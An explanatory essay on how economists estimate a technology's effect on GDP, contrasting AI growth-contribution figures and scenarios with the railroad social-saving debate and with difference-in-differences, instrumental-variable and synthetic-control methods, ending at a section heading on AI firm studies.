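# Estimating the GDP effect of a new technology: counterfactual methods and the credibility of large numbers

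## What a GDP effect is measured against

A technology's effect on gross domestic product (GDP) is the difference between what an economy produces with the technology and what it would have produced without it. GDP is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year or a quarter. Statistical agencies can measure it only for the economy that has the technology, because the economy without it never existed. Economists therefore have to construct the path GDP would have taken without the technology, called the counterfactual path, and their estimates of the technology's effect can differ enormously depending on how they do it. Economic historians have tried this for railroads, and since 2023 the most common subject has been artificial intelligence (AI).

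Here are three statements about AI and the US economy, all of which sound true:

- AI investment accounted for most of the growth in the first half of 2025.
- The data-centre boom has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent.
- AI will raise GDP by 8 percent by 2030.

Two of these figures come from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that spending on information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of GDP, made up 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom at 0.3 percent. The 8 percent figure is the middle of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026).

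These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The 92 percent is a share of measured growth, calculated without a counterfactual. The 0.3 percent is the gap between an economy with the boom and a simulated one without it. The 8 percent is the gap between two paths for 2030, neither of which anyone has observed.

### A share of growth is not an effect

*Gross domestic product (GDP)*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives the official US definition in two equivalent forms. GDP is value added, which is everything that industry and government produce minus what they use up in producing it. It is also the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports (exports minus imports).

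GDP is a sum, so its growth can be split among its components. If AI-related investment rises from 4 to 5 in an economy of 100, while everything else rises from 96 to 96.1, GDP grows by 1.1 percent. AI-related investment supplies 1.0 of the 1.1 percentage points, or 91 percent of the growth. This is called a growth contribution, and it is a good description of where spending rose. Rubinton and Patro (2026) calculate it for the US in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*.

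Subtracting AI spending from GDP growth is misleading when the result is read as a counterfactual. IMF (2026) reads it this way when it states that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. In the example, that reading requires the other 96 to have grown by exactly 0.1 whether or not the AI spending happened. Furman did not believe this of the real economy. He added to his 2025 calculation that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. In the example, growth without the boom would then be 0.6 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from the simple subtraction.

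Imports cause a second problem. If firms spend 0.75 of the extra 1.0 on foreign servers, the investment line still shows the full 1.0, and the subtraction turns up under net exports, which is part of "everything else". So the AI category looks stronger than the domestic production behind it, and the rest of the economy looks weaker than it was. (Furman gives imports as almost the whole reason why his simulated effect is so small.)

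### Productivity, and which kind

Many estimates are about productivity, and two measures share that name. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means equipment, buildings, software and the like. The handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives the formula, which in its simplest form is

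TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth).

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. In the US the conventional figures are 60 and 40 percent. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours by 0.5 percent and capital by 4 percent. Labour productivity grows by 2.5 percent. TFP grows by 3 − 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 percent. The other 1.4 points of labour productivity growth come from each worker having more capital to work with, which economists call capital deepening. (The full version also adjusts for changes in workers' skills and experience.)

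Labour productivity and TFP can grow at very different rates. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while one measure of TFP grew by 0.07 percent, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That TFP measure removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and machines harder. TFP is the growth that measured inputs don't explain, so it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as technology.

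When a technology makes only some kinds of work cheaper, its effect on GDP depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they use per one percent change in the ratio of the prices. Suppose a sandwich shop buys bread and filling, and the price of filling halves relative to bread. With an elasticity of 0.5, the shop uses about 41 percent more filling per loaf, and its spending on filling relative to bread falls to about 71 percent of its earlier level. Bread now takes up more of the budget, and even very cheap filling won't let the shop sell many more sandwiches unless it also gets more bread. With an elasticity of 2, the shop would use four times as much filling per loaf, and its spending on filling relative to bread would double. Korinek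 and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 between work tasks, so under that assumption the tasks that AI does not make cheaper hold back output.

### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is the percentage gap between GDP with and without the technology at a given date. A growth effect is the change in the annual growth rate, in percentage points. If a technology leaves GDP 3 percent higher after ten years, its level effect is 3 percent and its average growth effect is about 0.3 points a year. If the same gain took two years, the average growth effect would be about 1.5 points a year. A growth effect of 0.3 points a year that lasts thirty years instead of ten leaves GDP about 9 percent higher.

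Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to think in levels first and then work out the growth rate. They suspect that most people, if asked how much richer a country will be in 15 years, would give answers that imply far lower growth rates than the ones they quote when asked about growth directly. An economy has to grow by 4.7 percent a year to double in 15 years, and by 16.6 percent a year to become ten times as large. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling in 15 years requires growth of about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten.

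A claim that a technology will double GDP in 15 years could mean double today's GDP or double what GDP would have been without the technology. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, it would be about 35 percent larger after 15 years. Doubling today's GDP in that time would therefore put GDP only about 49 percent above its counterfactual path and add 2.7 percentage points to annual growth. Reaching twice the counterfactual GDP would require growth of 6.8 percent a year.

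The 8 percent scenario can be reported with many different headline figures. All the figures below describe the same simulated economy in Korinek and colleagues (the average and the "extra years" are simple arithmetic on their numbers).

| Way of stating it | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| GDP at the start of 2030, against the no-AI path | 8.3 percent higher |
| GDP at the start of 2030, against 2024 | 22.1 percent higher (12.7 percent without AI) |
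| Growth over the last twelve months | 5.4 percent, against 2 percent |
| Average extra growth since 2024 | about 1.4 points a year |
| Extra years of ordinary growth | about four |
| TFP, against the no-AI path | 3.1 percent higher |

A writer can make the result sound dramatic by quoting 22 percent or 5.4 percent, or dull by quoting 1.4 points or the TFP figure. Extra capital accounts for most of the difference between the TFP gain and the GDP gain. Converting an effect into months of ordinary growth is probably most useful for small numbers. On a 2 percent trend, Furman's 0.3 percent equals about two months of growth.

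Older estimates have also been reported in several forms. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists four versions of Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate: 7 percent of world GDP, almost $7 trillion, 1.5 points of growth a year, and a 15 percent increase in productivity over ten years. These versions are not interchangeable, because productivity and world GDP are different quantities.

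Mixing levels with growth rates produces errors. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios in which GDP growth reaches 18 percent a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. That ratio divides an annual growth rate by a cumulative gain. If growth of 18 percent a year lasted ten years, GDP would end up about 330 percent above a 2 percent trend, which is more than 400 times Acemoglu's figure, so the article understates the disagreement.

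### What would have happened instead

A baseline is the path that a study assumes the economy would have taken without the technology. Other parts of the economy would almost always have been different too, although it is tempting to remove only the technology and hold everything else fixed.

Without the new technology, people would have used the next-best one. Say a contract review takes an hour by hand, 40 minutes with older software and 30 minutes with an AI tool. The tool saves 50 percent of the time compared with working by hand, but only 25 percent compared with the software. If firms would otherwise have used the software, a GDP estimate should use the 25 percent figure.

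Without the technology, workers and money would also have gone elsewhere. The electricians who wire data centres would have wired other buildings, and lenders would have financed other projects. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) puts AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, some 2 percent of GDP, and reports Goldman Sachs's finding that this spending displaces some other technology investment and construction and raises companies' borrowing costs. The bank's economists think this crowding out is modest, but the counterfactual path should still include some of the displaced projects and the lower interest rates. Adjustment can also increase an effect, as when a technology raises the return on investment and firms add capital that they would not have added otherwise.

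The baseline's growth rate is also an assumption. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, based partly on the postwar average for TFP. That average already includes the effects of computers and the internet, so a 2 percent baseline assumes that other innovations of similar importance would have kept arriving without AI. If US GDP is 22.1 percent above its 2024 level at the start of 2030, as in the scenario, the AI effect is about 12 percent against a baseline of 1.5 percent annual growth and about 5 percent against one of 2.5 percent. The model instead calculates the gap from assumptions about AI and then adds it to the baseline, so a reader needs both to tell how large the projected economy is.

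### Estimates of the past, forecasts and scenarios

A retrospective estimate is about the past, so at least one of the two paths it compares is on record. Furman's 0.3 percent is one example. Another is the finding in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. The paper also finds that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

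A forecast is a claim about what is likely, while a scenario is a calculation of what would follow from given inputs. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, distinguishes them by whether the number allows for bottlenecks, prices and politics, and whether it comes with probabilities. His example is a paper on how firms might finance data centres. It assumed, deep in an appendix, a buildout of 188 gigawatts by 2032, and arrived at a cost of 3.2 percent of GDP a year. Within weeks, people online were repeating the 3 percent as what the country would spend. Greenstein considers half that figure plausible.

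Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios, including the one that gives 8 percent, "are not predictions," and they attach no probabilities to them. "AI will raise GDP by 8 percent by 2030" therefore misreports the paper. When they ran the answers from a large survey of US adults through the model, the median result was 8.6 percent. The scenario's inputs are thus close to what the public expects, which is weak evidence about what will happen.

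*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides actual forecasts, collected from experts and the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Better information about AI capabilities would therefore not, by itself, resolve most of their disagreement.

### GDP and welfare

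GDP records what people pay, so it can miss much of the value of a free service. It also leaves out unpaid work at home. If a chatbot helps someone do their own tax return, GDP doesn't rise, and it may fall if they used to pay an accountant.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the missing value by offering each person in a US survey one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay), up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only around $14 billion in 2025. A later survey wave puts the surplus at $183 billion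 in July 2026, about half a percent of US GDP, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

This estimate of the surplus is uncertain. The median user wanted only about $11 to give up the tools, and applying that figure to every user would give a total of about $16 billion. The mean is the correct figure to multiply by the number of users, but it depends on a minority with very high valuations. Because 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500, the estimate also depends on the highest amount the researchers offered, and the offers were hypothetical. Nearly half of the users also use the tools for work, where some of the value may already show up in output, so adding the surplus to a GDP effect risks counting that value twice. Korinek and colleagues leave household use out of their model. A small GDP effect can therefore accompany a substantial gain in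 welfare. GDP can also rise without such a gain, as it does when people spend money on repairs after an accident.

### The steps of an estimate

Whatever the method, getting from a technology to a percentage of GDP involves roughly these steps, though some methods run several of them together:

1. Choose the baseline, including what people would have used instead.
2. Put a number on the direct saving, meaning how much cheaper or better the technology makes the work it touches.
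3. Decide on adoption: how much of that work people actually do with the technology, and by when.
4. Work out how inputs respond. Firms may invest more, workers may change jobs, and interest rates may rise.
5. Aggregate, which means turning savings in some activities into a change for the whole economy. The elasticity of substitution comes in here.
6. Check the result against data that played no part in producing it. For the railroads historians can do this with a century of records, while for a scenario about 2030 most of the data do not exist yet.

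## Removing a technology from history: the American railroads

By 1889 American railroads carried about five times as much freight as boats did, and many historians held that the country could not have grown as it did without railroads. Economists have since estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had had none, and their answers run from under 3 percent of national income to about 27 percent. The estimates cover the same railroads in the same year and use much the same freight rates, so nearly all of the difference comes from method.

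Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, began the argument by pointing out that shippers' switch from canals to railroads is weak evidence of the railroads' value. Suppose a Chicago merchant earns nine cents on each bushel of wheat he sends east, and rail becomes two cents a bushel cheaper than water. Switching raises his profit by 22 percent, so he and every other merchant switch. But the country saves only two cents a bushel. On all the wheat that made such journeys in 1890, the saving came to $3.3 million, in an economy of about $12 billion.

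### The social saving

Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to ship the freight of 1890 between the same places without railroads. He called the difference the social saving:

social saving = (cost per ton without railroads − cost per ton with them) × tons shipped with railroads

If 100 tons go by rail at $1 a ton, and the canal would have charged $2 a ton, the social saving is $100. Dividing this by national income gives the saving as a share of income. *Social Savings* (Leunig 2010), a survey of the method, notes that this share equals the productivity gain in transport times transport's share of GDP, which is also what Hulten's theorem gives for an efficient economy.

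Fogel started with long-distance shipments of wheat, corn, beef and pork from Midwestern cities to the East and South, which totaled about 15.7 million tons. From a random sample of 30 routes, he estimated an average distance of 926 miles by rail and 1,574 by water. Water was much cheaper per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile). For grain from Chicago to New York, the rate per ton-mile was 0.14 cents by water and 0.52 cents by rail. Even with the longer routes, freight charges would have been $38 million a year lower by water.

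Merchants evidently had reasons to pay more for rail, and Fogel put a price on each of them.

| Cost of doing without long-distance railroads | $ million a year |
| --- | --- |
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Public spending on canals and rivers that tolls did not cover | 18 |
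| Total | 70 |

Fogel estimated what it would have cost to rely on canals even though boats were slow and the water froze for five months of the year, the usual reasons given for why canals couldn't replace railroads. He argued that merchants could have coped with both problems by keeping half a year's shipments in warehouses near their customers. That would have tied up $297 million of goods. Interest at 6 percent, plus $30 million for storage, brings the total cost of the delays and ice to $48 million.

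The total of $70 million is about 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP that these studies use. Even if the railroads had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 percent of GNP. The estimate depends far more on the assumed alternative to rail than on the rail rate. Fogel's rough figure was $4 billion, more than a third of GNP, when the alternative was horse-drawn wagons at about 25 cents per ton-mile instead of boats.

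In his 1964 book, Fogel added the shorter trips from farms to Midwestern markets, where wagons did matter. He assumed that without railroads nobody would farm land more than 40 miles from navigable water, so the loss there could be at most what the land earned, about $154 million a year. On land nearer the water, he counted $94 million in extra transport costs. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2013) adds up his figures for long and short trips to $321 million, or 2.7 percent of GNP. Fogel also made a cruder estimate of at most 4.7 percent, which covered all freight, including industrial goods, but not passengers.

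He then considered what people would have built instead. Working from detailed maps, with routes and gradients, he laid out 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles. He estimated that the canals would have avoided 30 percent of the loss on farm-to-market trips. In a review of the book, the economic historian Lance Davis reports that canals and better roads together reduce this loss from 2.1 percent of GNP to about 1 percent.

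Davis sums up the book as finding that, without railroads, the country would not have reached its income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March. This three-month delay looks too short. In 1962 Fogel equated a 1 percent loss of national income with a three-month delay, so at the same rate a 2.7 percent loss would mean a delay of about eight months.

### Why fixed demand was supposed to give an upper bound

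The formula holds the quantity of freight fixed, but people ship less when shipping costs more. In the example above, suppose the canal's price of $2 would have cut shipments from 100 tons to 50. The people who still ship lose $1 a ton. Those who stop lose less than $1 a ton, because otherwise they would have paid the $2. If the quantity always falls in proportion to the rise in price, the total loss is $69, so the social saving of $100 overstates the loss.

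Leunig shows that this overstatement grows with the size of the price change. If a technology cuts a price to a tenth, and demand responds in the same way, the true gain is only 26 percent of the social saving. The correction is smaller for Fogel's farm freight, where prices changed less. Fogel accepted the point when other economists pressed him on it, and calculated in 1979 that a realistic demand response would lower his agricultural estimate by 28 percent.

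Fogel deliberately overestimated the benefit of railroads to test whether they were indispensable. If even an inflated estimate came out at a few percent, they weren't. He also assumed that the shipping pattern of 1890 would stay the same, although without railroads farmers could have grown more food in the East. As Leunig says, this approach is sensible for testing indispensability but poor for measuring how much railroads were worth.

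Several objections cut the other way:

- **Prices may differ from costs.** The gain to society is the fall in the cost of transport, and Fogel had data only on what carriers charged. If railroads charged well above cost, he understated the saving. His calculation with free rail travel limits the possible error on long-distance routes, though not on the short ones.
- **The canals might have filled up.** Fogel assumed that water rates would stay the same with far more traffic. The Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million. He thought that it might have had to carry 13 million without railroads, but that the larger canal which later replaced it could have handled this easily.
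- **Cheap transport may have made other industries more productive.** The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that factories with access to bigger markets could grow and cut their unit costs. He suggested that the total benefit could be ten times the social saving. David named no industries where this had happened. (Leunig offers Sears, whose mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897 and depended on fast delivery.)

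David's objection is the most damaging because it removes the upper bound. If the rest of the economy gains from expanding, people who stop shipping impose a loss on others that the formula leaves out. For decades, nobody had a good estimate of that loss.

### Looking for the gain in the price of land

Donaldson and Hornbeck kept Fogel's focus on farming, but they estimated how the value of farmland depends on transport instead of assuming it, as Fogel had.

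They built a digital map of the railroads, canals, navigable rivers, lakes and coastal routes of 1870 and 1890, and added wagon routes connecting each county to them. Like Fogel, they used national average rates: 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 by water (including costs such as the extra stocks) and 23.1 by wagon, plus 50 cents a ton for each transfer. A computer found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, about five million calculations. Ten miles by wagon cost roughly as much as 400 miles by rail or water, so the distance from a farm to the nearest track or landing dominates the results.

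From these costs they calculated each county's market access, which is its access to people elsewhere who might buy its goods or sell it theirs:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

The trade cost is a multiple of the price of the goods, so 1.2 means transport adds 20 percent. The exponent θ measures how fast trade falls off as transport gets more expensive, and they set it at 3.8. A city of 100,000 people then counts as about 50,000 if transport adds 20 percent, and as about 21,000 if it adds 50 percent. New track hundreds of miles away can change a county's market access, so the measure captures gains and losses from railroads built elsewhere, which a comparison of counties with and without track would miss.

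Donaldson and Hornbeck compared 2,327 counties between 1870 and 1890 and found that 1 percent more market access raised the value of farmland by about 1.1 percent. They used land values because land can't move. If a county becomes a better place to produce, workers and capital arrive until they earn no more there than elsewhere, and the remaining gain goes to landowners.

Companies may have built railroads where farmland was about to boom anyway. So Donaldson and Hornbeck looked only at access to markets more than 100 miles away, which local conditions are less likely to affect, and got a similar estimate. When they held constant all the track within 40 miles of a county, the estimate fell to 0.62, though measurement error may account for part of that drop. Another test, based on counties that already had good water transport, gave an estimate above 1.1.

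Donaldson and Hornbeck deleted the railroads from the map, recalculated every route and applied their elasticity of land value with respect to market access, 1.1. They found that the total value of farmland would have fallen by 64 percent. All US farmland earned about $642 million a year, or 5.35 percent of GNP, and losing 64 percent of that would have cut GNP by about 3.4 percent. With their lower elasticity estimate of 0.62, the loss would be about 2.3 percent. The revised version, published in 2016, put the loss at 3.2 percent.

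This method could never have produced a large number, because even if all U.S. farmland had become worthless, the estimated loss would have been 5.35 percent of GNP. Donaldson and Hornbeck acknowledge that a case that railroads were indispensable would have to rest on other industries or on faster technological progress. They also left out any gain to workers and consumers.

Donaldson and Hornbeck were less optimistic than Fogel about substitutes for the railroads. The 5,000 miles of canals he proposed would have avoided only 13 percent of the loss in land value, and better country roads about 20 percent. His canals would have brought most land within 40 miles of cheap transport, but by 1890 the average farmer's wagon trip to a railroad was only about 10 miles. Without competition from railroads, boat owners might also have raised their prices, which would have made the loss 22 percent larger.

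### When expansion is worth more than it costs

Both methods assume that the economy outside transport is efficient, which means that an extra worker or ton of material adds exactly as much value as it costs. Under this assumption, if a factory closes for lack of a railroad, its workers and materials are worth just as much somewhere else, and the country loses nothing beyond the transport costs or the land value.

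Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped that assumption. A factory might spend $80 on labour, materials and capital to make goods worth $100. It could make more at the same unit cost, but it stays too small because it would have to lower its price to sell more, or because it can't get a loan to expand. Each further $80 of inputs would therefore produce another $100 of goods. If cheaper freight makes the factory expand, society gains $20 for each extra $80 of inputs, even though the factory is no better at making anything.

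Economists use the term "distortion" for anything that keeps the factory too small, such as a markup (the excess of price over the cost of one more unit) or restricted borrowing. In the manufacturing censuses of 1860 to 1880, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg treated the 20-cent gap as evidence of distortions.

They then compared 1,802 counties. Where market access grew by an extra 24 percent, manufacturing revenue grew by an extra 19 percent, spending on inputs by 16 to 20 percent, and the surplus of revenue over costs by 20 percent. Output for a given amount of inputs barely changed, and the distortions didn't shrink. Counties with better access had more factories, of about the same size and efficiency.

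This means that Fogel's social saving is no longer an upper bound. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 tons disappear when freight costs $2. If each ton carries goods worth $2 more than they cost to make and ship, a surplus that the shipper doesn't take into account, losing those 50 tons raises the total loss by $100, from $69 to $169. That is more than the social saving of $100. If nobody had shipped less, the loss would have been exactly $100. The more people respond to the price of freight, the more the railroad is worth, which is the reverse of Fogel's reasoning.

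For the whole country, Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a model in which goods and workers move between counties. Most of their result comes from one multiplication:

0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234

Here 0.132 is the average gap between what inputs add and what they cost, per dollar of sales. The 1.11 is the fall in the logarithm of inputs without railroads, which means the country uses about two-thirds less labour, capital and materials. The 1.6 is total sales divided by GDP, which is above one because firms sell materials to each other. The product, also in logarithms, corresponds to a loss of about 21 percent. The full model gives 26.7 percent because production also shifts away from the counties where distortions were largest.

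The 26.7 percent is the lost surplus of output over the cost of inputs, as a share of GDP. GDP itself would fall by far more, because the US population is 66 percent smaller in this calculation. The figure excludes the direct savings on transport that Fogel measured, which would add to the loss.

### Where the people would have been

The population falls so far because Hornbeck and Rotemberg hold workers' living standards fixed. If life in the United States is worse without railroads, people leave or never arrive until those who remain are as well off as before. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also try other assumptions.

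| US population in 1890 without railroads | Productivity loss, share of GDP | Fall in workers' living standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | none |

A 33 percent fall in population corresponds roughly to an America without its immigrants and their children. The 51 percent case uses the speed at which workers actually moved between US counties. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true figure lies between the extremes. With an unchanged population, adding Fogel's 2.7 percent to their 5.5 percent gives 8.2 percent, about three times his estimate.

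The large estimates are losses to the United States. The loss to the world would have been smaller, because people who never emigrated would still have worked and produced something elsewhere, in Ireland or Germany for instance. The model also assumes that America could borrow as much capital as it wanted at a fixed price, so without railroads that capital goes elsewhere too.

The large estimate depends on both a big change in inputs and a gap between what those inputs add to output and what they cost. A mobile population alone doesn't produce it. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's published version, the population also falls, by 58 percent, but the loss is still 3.2 percent, because in an efficient economy the missing workers would have added only what they were paid.

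### How solid are the distortions?

With no distortions, the additional loss is zero. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had spending data only for manufacturing, and assumed that farms and other businesses in a county were as distorted as its factories. The estimated loss falls from 26.7 to 16.5 percent if manufacturing alone was distorted, and to 20.2 percent if capital was used efficiently. Their 99 percent confidence interval runs from 24.7 to 26.9 percent, but it reflects only chance variation in the measured distortions, not uncertainty about farms and migration, which matters far more.

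The census also missed some costs. Any unrecorded expense, such as the owner's own work or compensation for risk, makes a firm look more profitable than it was, and this method then counts the difference as a distortion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg adjusted the recorded spending on labour and capital in several ways and got moderately smaller losses. They also note that the gap in US manufacturing was larger in 1997, at around 0.3, so their figures for the nineteenth century are not unusually high. This comparison is somewhat reassuring, though unrecorded costs could inflate a modern estimate too.

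Other work on imperfect competition has found much smaller effects. Leunig cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who calculated that imperfect competition added about 10 percent to the benefits of cheaper transport in Britain in the late 1990s. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's most cautious case, distortions triple the benefits. How much distortions add must depend heavily on how far the economy expands in response to cheaper transport.

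The size of the estimated loss also depends on how much of the technology is removed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the loss in 1890 would have been 2.6 percent if railroad construction had stopped in 1880, and 15.6 percent if it had stopped in 1860. Doubling all railroad rates would have caused a loss of 8.7 percent. These figures all use the same assumption as their estimate of 26.7 percent for removing every railroad.

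### Where the three estimates agree

The direct benefit of the railroads was about 3 percent of national income. Fogel got 2.7 percent from transport costs and land rents, and Donaldson and Hornbeck got 3.2 percent from land values. Hornbeck and Rotemberg got 3.5 percent when they calculated the loss in land values with their own model. These studies share data and freight rates, so they are not fully independent, but all three estimates of the direct effect are small.

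They also agree that railroads were most valuable where they replaced wagons. Leunig reports that 85 percent of one of Fogel's estimates came from wagon transport. The busy main lines mattered less than their traffic suggests, because they often ran alongside good water routes. All three find that new canals would have made up for only part of the loss. Fogel puts the share at 30 percent for farm-to-market trips, Donaldson and Hornbeck at 13 percent of the loss in land value, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg at 12 percent of the loss in productivity.

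The disagreement is about whether businesses in the rest of the American economy were close to their efficient size in 1890. If they were, roughly 3 percent is the reasonable estimate. A total of perhaps 8 to 17 percent is defensible if they were much too small, even without assuming that the population would have been half as large. That range also depends on distortions in farming, for which Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no detailed data.

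## Comparing places and firms that adopt with those that do not

Donaldson and Hornbeck could estimate the value of market access because railroads reached some counties much sooner than others. When a technology spreads unevenly, economists can use the places or firms without it to estimate what would have happened to the adopters if they hadn't adopted it. This avoids having to guess what canals would have charged, but it requires comparable non-adopters, which are hard to find because firms that adopt early are rarely typical.

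### Difference-in-differences

The simplest method needs output for both groups, before and after adoption. Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 112 at firms that adopt, and from 80 to 88 at firms that don't. The adopters were ahead to begin with, so comparing 112 with 88 would be a mistake. Difference-in-differences compares the changes:

effect = (112 − 100) − (88 − 80) = 4

On this reckoning the adopters would have reached 108 anyway, and the technology raised their output by 3.7 percent.

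The gap is causal only if both groups would have changed equally without the technology, an assumption known as parallel trends. Equal change could mean the same amount or the same percentage. The non-adopters grew by 8 units, which was 10 percent. If the adopters would also have grown by 10 percent, they would have reached 110, and the effect is only 1.8 percent. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't establish what would have happened afterwards.

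*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) applies the method to AI. It compares firms by the share of their payroll that went to occupations generative AI can perform, measured before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms probably adopt it sooner, so the earlier payroll is a safer basis for comparison than adoption. The comparison could still be biased, because the more exposed firms may already have been growing faster and because demand for digital services shifted after the pandemic.

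### Instrumental variables

An instrument is something that changes adoption and has no other route to output. Say that firms near old telephone exchanges are 20 percentage points more likely to be online, and produce 1 percent more on average. If the exchanges matter only because of the internet, then

effect of going online = difference in output ÷ difference in adoption = 1% ÷ 0.20 = 5%

If the exchanges are also in towns with better roads, and the roads account for half of the extra output, the true effect is 2.5 percent. This error grows much larger when the instrument barely changes adoption. If adoption differed by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the same half a percent of extra output from roads would add 25 percentage points to the estimate. Even a valid instrument gives the effect only for firms whose decision to adopt depended on it, and other firms may gain more or less.

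Czernich, Falck and colleagues (2011), in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, needed an instrument because rich, growing countries buy more broadband. Early broadband ran over existing telephone and cable television networks, so countries with more of these could connect more people. They used the old networks to predict each country's maximum broadband use, and assumed that use rose towards that ceiling along an S-shaped curve. They then related predicted use to growth in 25 mostly rich OECD countries from 1996 to 2007. An extra 10 percentage points of broadband use raised growth in GDP per head by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The old networks did not predict the spread of mobile phones or computers, which is some evidence that they didn't simply reflect enthusiasm for technology.

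That growth effect can't have lasted, because at 30 percent broadband use it would imply 2.7 to 4.5 points of extra growth every year, which is more than rich countries usually grow in total. The same study's estimate of the effect on the level of income is easier to believe. According to *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), a summary from the ifo Institute in Munich, income per head was 2.7 to 3.9 percent higher after a country introduced broadband. Cai and Wu found a weaker relationship among Chinese cities between 2005 and 2019. Where growth in broadband penetration was 10 points higher, GDP per head grew 0.4 points faster. Their estimate links GDP growth to the spread of broadband, so it implies that the extra growth ends once penetration stops rising.

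*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. A thriving industry might buy robots with its profits, which would make robots look more useful than they are. Graetz and Michaels therefore also used an instrument, the share of an industry's work before robots were common that consisted of tasks robots could later do. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 percent over the whole period. TFP also rose, and output prices fell. The main doubt is whether industries with many replaceable tasks were also changing for other reasons, such as moving work abroad.

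### Synthetic control

When a single region adopts a technology, no other region may resemble it closely enough to serve as a comparison. Synthetic control uses a weighted average of several. The inputs are GDP and other characteristics of the adopting region before adoption, and the same data for a pool of regions that didn't adopt. A computer chooses the weights w to

minimise Σₘ vₘ (Xₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)², with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

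Here Xₘ is the adopter's value for characteristic m, such as GDP in a particular year, Xⱼₘ is the value for region j in the pool, and vₘ sets how much that characteristic counts. In this example, the adopter starts using the technology after year 3, and weights of 60 and 40 percent give a perfect match up to then.

| GDP per head | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
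| Region A | 110 | 112 | 114 | 117 |
| Region B | 85 | 89.5 | 89 | 92 |
| 60% A + 40% B | 100 | 103 | 104 | 107 |
| Adopter | 100 | 103 | 104 | 112 |

The estimated effect in year 4 is 5, or 4.7 percent. A match over three years could easily be luck, so researchers want a much longer record. They also repeat the calculation for each region in the pool as if it had adopted, and check how often a gap this large appears. For the gap to be causal, the weighted average must show how the adopter would have done without the technology, no other shock can have hit the adopter in year 4, and the technology must not have affected regions A and B. The weights can't be negative, so a region richer than all the others has no good match. This is a problem for studying technologies, because the richest places often adopt first.

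The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the synthetic control method in 2003 to estimate how much terrorism had reduced GDP per head in the Basque Country. They compared the region with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, about 85 percent Catalonia and 15 percent Madrid, and found that its actual GDP per head fell about 10 percent below that average.

### What AI has done for the firms that use it

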